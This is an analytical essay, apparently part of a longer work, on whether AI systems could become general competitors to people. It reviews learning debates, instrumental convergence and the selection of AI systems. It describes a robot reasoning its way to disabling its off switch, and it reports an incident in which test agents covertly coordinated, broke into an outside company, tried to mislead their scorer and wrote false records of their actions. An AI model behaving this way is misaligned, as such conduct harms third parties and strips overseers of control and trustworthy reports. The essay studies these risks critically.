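The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, accepts that models and animals start from different places, but thinks developers had little choice. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it had to learn to run by twitching its muscles at random, it would make little progress, but evolution gave it a good starting point. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet documents instead, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He describes the resulting systems as ghosts, imperfect replicas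 distilled from human documents, and thinks that further training could make them more like animals.

Karpathy learned the value of a good starting point at OpenAI, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He worked there on an early project to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. They pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so they had nothing to learn from. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with ten options at each step and only one of them right. An agent that guesses succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If pretraining raises its chance of choosing correctly to 80% at each step, it succeeds with probability

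0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can then build on its successes.

Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, but a model trained to continue text has no goal outside the text, so in his view it has no standard for a right or wrong action. He thinks language is a thin layer on top of what people share with other animals, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

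Sutton also appeals to the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) he argued that methods that build in human knowledge do well at first but eventually lose to methods that improve with more computing. AlphaGo, for example, started from human games of Go, and AlphaZero later beat it without having seen any. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. They say that what AI can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit", as quoted by Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*

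In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation, so an agent has to keep learning wherever it is. Javed gives the example of a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. An expert would have to work out what artificial training data for the drone should look like, which wouldn't be necessary if it learned from its own flights.

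Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world, and that squirrels aren't evidence for learning from nothing, because evolution prepared their brains. I find this reply convincing as a defence of starting with human text. Sutton concedes that prior knowledge isn't inherently harmful, but he objects that researchers become attached to it. That may be true, but researchers can change their minds.

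His claim about learning in use is better supported. The adjustable numbers in a deployed language model normally stay fixed, however many people it talks to, though the model can still adapt to its current input. Patel calculates that a version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its network for each token of training text, but 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token of input, some 35 million times as much. That helps explain why a model answers questions about a chapter better when the chapter is in its input. But the working memory disappears when the session ends, so the information is lost unless the agent has written notes.

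Karpathy thinks that models also memorize too much. He suspects they rely on stored knowledge when they should be reasoning, and wants to remove most of it, leaving a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. This resembles Zador's point about the small genome. If they are right, inheriting nearly everything people have written makes a model competent quickly but may not teach it well how to handle situations the writing doesn't cover.

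Sutton's view gives little support to the slow-evolution argument. He thinks the important ingredient is a learning ability that squirrels already have, and he expects engineers to build it.

### World models and cultural technologies

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, shares Sutton's doubts about text but puts more weight on observation. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that an AI system should learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how the system's actions would change that. The system could then try out plans in the model before acting. The model would predict a summary of the next scene instead of every pixel, leaving out unnecessary details such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

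LeCun often supports this with a calculation about young children. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A child receives about as much data through sight as there was in the text used to train Qwen3. Very little of it is language, and most of it adds little new information because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. Children born blind also learn to talk at close to the usual age without any of this visual data.

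Some evidence suggests the approach works for robots. In 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories absent from its training data. The tasks were simple, but after training on so much video the model needed little robot data to do them, much as Karpathy would expect of a good starting point.

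The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that language models are developing into minds. She, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that these models belong in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A library contains more knowledge than any reader, but people don't worry that it will compete with them.

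This is a good description of what pretraining does, and it explains how a model can know so much without having investigated anything. Human culture also passes on skills that no individual could work out alone. Patel gave Sutton the example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that young hunters have to copy their elders. But those hunters also improve the technique. Whether the description still fits agents, which act and react to results, depends on whether they too can improve on what they copy.

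### The objection from living organisms

Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman deny that any algorithm can do this in general. Their *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) and Jaeger's later paper make the strongest biological case against AGI. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals and dealing with problems that nobody has defined.
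2. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has goals of its own.
3. AI systems don't make themselves, and people supply their goals.
4. The possible uses of things are too open-ended for any algorithm to list in advance.

So AI of the current kind will not have general intelligence.

The first step resembles premise 1 of the slow-evolution argument and has the same limit, since much paid work doesn't require choosing goals. Jaeger grants that algorithms can outdo people at well-defined tasks.

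The second step rests on how cells work. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into working parts such as the membrane. They can do this only because the cell keeps its internal chemistry within narrow limits, and it needs the membrane to control what gets in and out to stay within those limits. Each part of the process depends on the others, and a cell that stops working falls apart. Jaeger concludes that staying alive is a goal nobody gave the cell. A program, by contrast, can sit on a disk for years without doing anything to preserve itself.

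This is a real difference, but it doesn't explain much about creative initiative. Bacteria maintain themselves but don't take on creative projects, while people devote years to chess or pure mathematics, which do nothing for their survival. Jaeger could reply that evolution and culture developed such goals from the drive to stay alive. But then much of people's motivation also comes from processes that began before they were born, and he would need to explain why training can't give a machine motivation in a similar way. The fact that a program has nothing at stake doesn't show that it can't pursue a goal persistently.

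López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) share Jaeger's interest in self-making systems, but in *A Matter of Time* they warn that treating agency as a basic property of life risks "descriptive vitalism" unless someone explains how it could emerge gradually from simpler matter. They distinguish self-maintenance, goal-directedness, agency and the ability to create new possibilities, and look for ways to test for each. They agree that organisms' purposes come from within, but don't think this alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

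The third step is true of today's systems, since people write the code, build the chips and choose the training. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-producing processes, as simple ones have for decades. He expects any such simulation to be incomplete, partly because of a mathematical argument by the biologist Robert Rosen that no algorithm can fully capture an organism. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that Rosen's central proof is flawed. Even if the proof is sound, a general competitor doesn't have to be a complete copy of an organism to do the work. The same applies to Seth's view that consciousness depends on life, because a machine could lack consciousness and still take people's customers.

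### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman often illustrates the fourth step with a screwdriver. People can use one to drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape off putty. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent out the spear for a share of the catch. The list has no definite end, and no rule leads from one use to the next. Kauffman and his colleagues infer that no algorithm can list all the uses, and therefore that no algorithm can find new ones the way an organism does.

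The inference is too quick, because finding a new use for an object doesn't require a complete list of its uses. A camper who has lost a tent peg needs something long, stiff and thin enough to push into the ground. She looks through her car and finds that a map is too soft and a football is the wrong shape, but a screwdriver will do. A program could check 50 objects in the same way, even if "tent peg" had never appeared on a list of uses for screwdrivers. It could then test its choice by pushing the screwdriver into the ground.

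Listing the uses is, in one sense, easy. Given enough time, a program could print every possible English sentence of up to a hundred words, including a description of nearly every use anyone will ever think of. Almost all of its output would be rubbish, so the difficulty is in picking out what works. Search and learning are methods for finding a good answer among a vast number of bad ones.

Jaeger has a deeper version of the objection. The program checked for length and stiffness, but someone had to decide that those properties mattered. A screwdriver also conducts electricity, reflects light and has a smell. Narrowing down the problem requires knowing which properties are relevant, but finding that out requires a problem that has already been narrowed down. Jaeger thinks algorithms can't escape this circle because they operate in a "small world", where people have defined every variable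 in advance.

Organisms escape the circle through evolution rather than logic. By Jaeger's own account, a bacterium tells food from poison using evolved mechanisms. If a long process of selection can build in a sense of what matters, a long process of training might too. Language models already pick out the relevant properties of familiar objects fairly well, although nobody gave them a table of properties. A fixed set of tokens doesn't limit them to a fixed set of problems, any more than 26 letters limit English writers to problems the inventors of the alphabet knew about.

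People also have trouble finding new uses for things. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. Many failed to see that they could empty the box and use it as a shelf. Tests can show how well both people and machines find new uses for things.

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik ran one such test for *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). In one problem, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base, or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is associated with compasses, but only the teapot helps. Across such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 96%. GPT-4 did so 76% of the time, and other models did worse, some of them much worse. That fits Gopnik's view that models are better at passing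 on knowledge than at innovating. But a score of 76% is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms can't find new uses at all, and because GPT-4 is a 2023 model, the result may not hold for newer ones.

The agents that discovered the mid-jump throw on the simulated island did something closer to what Kauffman has in mind. Jaeger could fairly reply that the simulator was a small world in his sense, with fixed physics and a short list of possible actions. A stronger test would put robots in a real workshop and count how many uses they find for the tools that are not in any training data.

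### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

If models only copy, training them by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, should make them more reliable at what they could already do but shouldn't give them new abilities. Developers now do a lot of this training on tasks that a computer can check. Karpathy wrote in December 2025 that models trained this way develop strategies that look to people like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison 2025). In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%.

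That increase could come from new abilities or from better use of old ones. To tell the difference, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

An ability that is present but unreliable will therefore show up when *k* is large. The table gives an invented example with two problems, A and B.

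| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 5% | 5% | almost 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks nine times as good on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, found this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the originals when each had one attempt, but the originals caught up and often overtook them when both had hundreds. Because a model can reach a right answer by luck in that many attempts, the researchers also checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions. In this study, models gained new abilities by learning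 from a stronger model's answers but not by trial and error.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), by Aayush Karan and Yilun Du, supports the same conclusion. They nearly matched reinforcement learning on several tests without any further training. They only changed how they drew answers from the original model, favouring whole answers to which it already assigned a high probability.

Longer training has given different results. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that it had never solved before this training, however many attempts it was given. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Yiyou Sun and colleagues started with programming puzzles that a model had failed to solve in over a hundred attempts. They first gave it credit for partly correct programs, since it would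 otherwise have earned no reward. After a long period with almost no success, its scores on some kinds of puzzle suddenly rose to nearly perfect.

These new abilities may consist of old ones in new combinations. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then trained it with reinforcement learning to apply two in a row. It became better at longer chains it had never practised, while a model trained on worked examples of the same problems did not. Combining familiar ideas is one of Boden's three forms of creativity, so a sceptic can't dismiss this as copying.

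The studies conflict less than they seem to. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) controlled everything their small models learned, from pretraining onwards. Reinforcement learning added real ability when the practice problems were just beyond what a model could already do, but little when they were too easy or far out of reach. It carried a skill over to a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a few examples from that setting. So models can go beyond what they copied, but they seem to do it in small steps from a base that people supplied.

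Agents can also learn without any change to the network, as those on the simulated island did by keeping notes. This is evidence against Sutton's claim that language models don't change in response to what happens to them, although notes are a clumsy substitute for the practice that improves an animal's skills.

The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 would be much stronger evidence if their proofs turn out to be correct, because no human text contained those proofs. Outsiders can't tell how much of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining. The model may have combined published methods in new ways, but most mathematicians do that too.

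None of these experiments trained a model to choose its own goals. Biographies, letters and laboratory notebooks contain some examples of people doing this, so a language model has some to learn from. If Zhang, Neubig and Yue's result extends to initiative, developers could begin with projects slightly more open-ended than those agents already manage, and reward the ones that turn out well. This approach is untested for long projects, but it wouldn't require engineers to repeat human evolution.

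## Whether a capable AI system would compete with people

An AI system is a general competitor to people only if its gains can come at their expense. Ability alone doesn't guarantee that, just as a chess champion who never enters a tournament is no threat to the other players in her town. An AI system could learn to choose goals and pursue them for months without seeking anything that people want.

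### The drives that evolution gave animals

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that a very intelligent machine need not seek power, though people often assume it would because people often do. People want to survive and rise in rank because ancestors who wanted these things left more descendants. Machines have no such ancestors, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to have these drives unless someone built them in.

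In animals, the desire for rank varies separately from intelligence. Hens have a strict pecking order, while orangutans, which are far more intelligent, mostly live alone. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire for dominance, but an intelligent system might still seek power for some other reason.

The engineer Eric Drexler develops the argument in *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026. Animals that fail to stay alive leave no descendants, so all animal abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. AI training keeps whatever improves performance on a task, and the system's own survival is not part of the target. Thousands of copies of a system can share what each has learned, and one application may use dozens of models that each run briefly and stop. Drexler concludes that, by default, AI systems respond to requests and don't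 pursue goals of their own.

Drexler allows for exceptions, because human writing is full of characters who fear death and want power, and a language model can imitate them. He thinks developers can change such learned patterns more easily than an animal's drives, because the patterns depend on context. That is plausible for a chatbot that plays a villain when a user asks for one, but less certain for an agent after long reinforcement learning, which can strengthen the same habit across many kinds of tasks.

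In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". An evolved creature's goals are drives, tied to a sense of self, that it keeps in every situation and can't bargain away, while a digital system's goals are narrow targets that apply only in a particular context. Boudry similarly argues that language models only appear to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more descendants if the trick works, but a language model in use gains nothing by misleading anyone.

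The distinction is real, but it matters little to the people who lose out, just as it matters little to them whether a rival has feelings. Boudry's two categories also don't cover every system. An agent that works for a week towards a customer's goal has no animal drives, but its target isn't narrow either, because it has to choose many subgoals along the way.

### Resources and survival as means

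In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, unless its designers prevent this. Philosophers call the idea instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same means. Boudry quotes Stuart Russell's version, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

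Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves its off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A robot that simply maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death.

The designer can subtract a penalty *c* for tampering, and the robot will then tamper only if the chance of a shutdown exceeds *c*. With a penalty of 0.1, it leaves the switch alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 20%, leaving the switch alone scores 0.8 and disabling it scores 0.9, so the robot disables it. Designers can prevent tampering, as Omohundro acknowledged, but they have to predict how strong the incentive to tamper will be.

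In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result about keeping options open. In a simplified version, shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the system choose among *n* others. If its goal ranks all the outcomes at random, the chance that the best one requires staying on is

*n*/(*n* + 1)

or 90% when *n* is 9. But developers don't pick goals at random, and trained systems don't always choose the best means to their goals, so this percentage is not a forecast about real AI systems.

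Drexler accepts the logic of instrumental convergence but points out that it applies only to systems that act on final goals. A model can describe how a thief would rob a bank without robbing one. He adds that people who consider all highly capable AI dangerous must prove a universal claim, which he can refute by showing that some capable designs stay under control. That is a fair answer to the claim that danger is unavoidable, but whether people will face competition depends on which designs firms choose. Customers want agents that pursue a goal for hours, so firms already sell them.

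Seeking resources doesn't always lead to conflict. An agent can buy computing time within a budget, as a builder buys timber. Conflict becomes likely when the agent can get more by taking resources than by paying for them and no one reliably stops it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. Two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

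METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test's automated scorer worked, although an early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* said they were trying to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them as intended, so they looked for ways to mislead it. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small-scale false records of what an agent had done.

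The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators also inferred motives partly from agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused their behaviour.

According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents left their test environments to cheat, and METR itself has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

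#### Badly specified tasks

Many of the agents were mistakenly given tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. If only a pass counted, they could succeed only by cheating. In a comment on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, a reader similarly suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful for that.

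The faulty tasks explain why so many agents looked for a way around the rules, but not why they went so far. An employee with an impossible deadline may cut corners or complain, but she rarely breaks into another company. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to an extract in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The limits were therefore clear enough for an agent to notice and respect.

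#### Instrumental reasoning

METR's main finding fits Omohundro's argument well. Allies, access to other computers and information about the scorer were useful because they could help an agent pass its test. The goal of passing one test was enough to give an agent a reason to seek them, even without a lasting ambition.

This explanation is weaker for agents that helped others to their own disadvantage. Cotra reports that agents often worked for the group when doing so didn't help with their own tasks, and that several ended their runs early after volunteering for risky experiments. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let others take those risks.

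#### Something like a drive

Natural selection favours helping a relative if

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* measures how closely related they are. For an exact copy, *r* is 1, so a copy should help another whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. But natural selection takes many generations to produce such behaviour, and nobody had bred these agents to sacrifice themselves for copies.

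Training is a more likely source. OpenAI says it lets models delegate work to other agents in some of its training and testing. The models' training text also includes a great deal about people working in teams. OpenAI also says the model that eventually drove the incident came from reinforcement learning runs it had begun in May and June for research models it didn't plan to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by the writer Manton Reece (2026), the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

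Persistence that carries over from one task to another is closer to a drive than to the narrow targets Boudry describes. But it is not a survival instinct, because some agents gave up their own runs. The most convincing account combines all three explanations: faulty tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, instrumental reasoning led them to target the scorer, and training had made them reluctant to stop. Developers could test how much each factor matters by giving the same model the same tasks with an option to report that a task is impossible. If the attacks stopped, the faulty tasks were probably the main cause. If agents kept recruiting each other after finishing their own work, a learned drive would be the more likely cause.

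Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That fraction is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. She also makes a more testable prediction that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.

### Selection among AI systems

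AI systems might also acquire evolved drives of their own. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread more than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection, because companies make many different agents, base new versions on old ones, and copy those that succeed. He expects this to produce selfish agents. By "selfish" he means that an agent's behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whatever it intends, so an agent that replaces a worker can count as selfish without wanting anything.

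In his example, one company tells its agent "don't break the law", while a less scrupulous one says "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. If unscrupulous agents begin as 1% of those in use and get 10% more copies than honest ones in each generation, they will reach 99% after about 96 generations, or eight years at one generation a month.

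But people also decide which agents to withdraw. If they catch and withdraw a share *d* of the unscrupulous agents in each generation, the odds of finding one change by a factor of

1.1 × (1 − *d*)

which is below 1 if *d* is more than about 9%. The unscrupulous agents then die out. Accuracy matters too. If people also withdraw 20% of the honest agents by mistake, they have to catch more than 27% of the others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which behaviour that benefits people reduces how fast AI systems reproduce. People can compensate by giving resources to the systems they favour, but if they direct those rewards too inaccurately, selection favours no such behaviour at all.

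#### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is how accurately individuals copy their traits. Another is whether small changes in design make small differences to success, which lets selection improve a design step by step. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on events like forest fires, which kill organisms regardless of fitness.

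Boudry and Friederich add dimensions on which AI development differs from evolution in the wild.

| Dimension | Wild animals | AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Random mutation and the mixing of genes | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | Almost entirely from parents | From any design that engineers can copy |
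| Selection | Nobody plans it | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but many breeders have selected for obedience and killed dogs that attacked people. The outcome depends on what the breeder wants, and some breeders wanted fighting dogs. They therefore say that a domesticated AI system need not be safe, since an army could breed lethal ones on purpose.

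Competition between firms doesn't necessarily undo this control. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if the systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human control and compete for computing power and money.

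### How far AI systems resemble dogs

Breeders often get traits they didn't select for. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes in Siberia purely for tameness, and some of their descendants also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Critics have pointed out that the foxes came from fur farms, where some of these traits may already have existed.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case in AI agents. They had twenty agents multiply and subtract five-digit numbers in a simulated market. All the agents ran the same model, with slightly different instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a profitable agent's. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no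 feedback.

In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, mistakes were free, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. At first, the average agent wrote 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, agents wrote 160 tokens on average, and their accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, although the market had never rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less also did less of the calculation, so selection for writing fewer tokens made them bad at arithmetic.

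Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which they expected longer answers to be more accurate, and real customers would soon notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. The result is still good reason to worry about qualities that customers can't easily check, such as whether a report leaves out inconvenient facts.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object that breeders can also miss rare faults. They say people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day. Boudry answers that dog breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and still got the dogs they wanted. That is true, but a dangerous dog can bite only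 the people near it, whereas a firm can put a faulty model into millions of homes in a day.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a future in which people decide which AI systems get computing power, but the systems determine how their successors vary. People would still choose among the variants, but only from those that AI had produced. Dog breeding is different because dogs don't design their puppies. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI systems redesigning themselves would plan the changes, so this wouldn't be blind selection. However, such planning protects people only if it takes their interests into account.

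An intelligent system might also recognise what its breeders want and hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich object that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness for its own benefit. They add that selfishness that built up gradually would have to escape the designers' notice over many generations. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from, but it is less reassuring about the agents in the Hugging Face case, which tried to mislead a scorer just to pass a test.

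Boudry and Friederich think borrowed designs make AI evolution less Darwinian, because lines of descent become tangled. But Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares such borrowing to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. Acquiring these genes helps bacteria adapt faster and makes them no easier for doctors to control.

The comparison with dogs therefore holds only while people control which systems get copied. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago, and they now kill farmers' sheep. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, though they accept that this ability didn't evolve. They want reproduction to stay under complete human control, which will be difficult for models that anyone can download. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing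 agents that copy themselves. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need a measurable test for when a system becomes able to evolve.

### Replacement without a motive

People could lose out to AI systems that never disobey. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms, states and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work people do now, these institutions will have less reason to consider what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose almost all their influence this way, even if no AI system ever tried to take it.

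Firms could keep giving AI more control even if most people disliked it, because a firm that pays staff to check all of its AI's decisions has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Hendrycks describes how firms might check carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake, and finally give the AI broad goals and control of money. Armies would face similar pressure if machines could react faster than officers.

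If people lost influence in one institution, they could also lose influence over another. Individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If wages fell and the profits of AI firms replaced them, the government would depend more on a few companies and less on its citizens. Those companies could use their wealth to influence the laws that govern them and the media that shape how people vote.

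Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and so need little from their citizens. Many such states are undemocratic, but researchers disagree about whether oil is the cause. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it stayed democratic as it grew rich. Its history suggests that voters can keep control of a new source of wealth if they secure that control early. People would also keep some economic power if they owned shares in the AI firms, directly or through a public fund.

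Boudry and Friederich's example of air safety is less reassuring when applied to workers replaced by AI. Passengers have a reason to avoid a dangerous airline because they could die in a crash, so the airline has a reason to protect them. When a firm replaces its staff with AI, its customers usually get a lower price, and the people who lose their jobs can't put pressure on the firm by refusing to buy from it. Ordinary competition therefore won't correct the problem, and any remedy has to come from governments, unions or owners.

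AI systems could also weaken people by giving them what they ask for. Drexler worries less about machines that fight for survival than about machines that developers have selected to please users. He points to social media feeds, which hold users' attention but can make them addicted and divided. An AI adviser that flatters its user could similarly weaken her judgement while she rates the adviser highly.

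The argument from gradual disempowerment assumes that AI systems will become good and cheap enough to replace most workers, so it isn't evidence that they will. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, economists should be able to measure wages making up a falling share of national income as AI spreads, and governments raising a smaller share of their revenue from workers. A fall in wages' share of income wouldn't be enough to prove them right, because voters might still tax the owners of AI systems and share out the proceeds.
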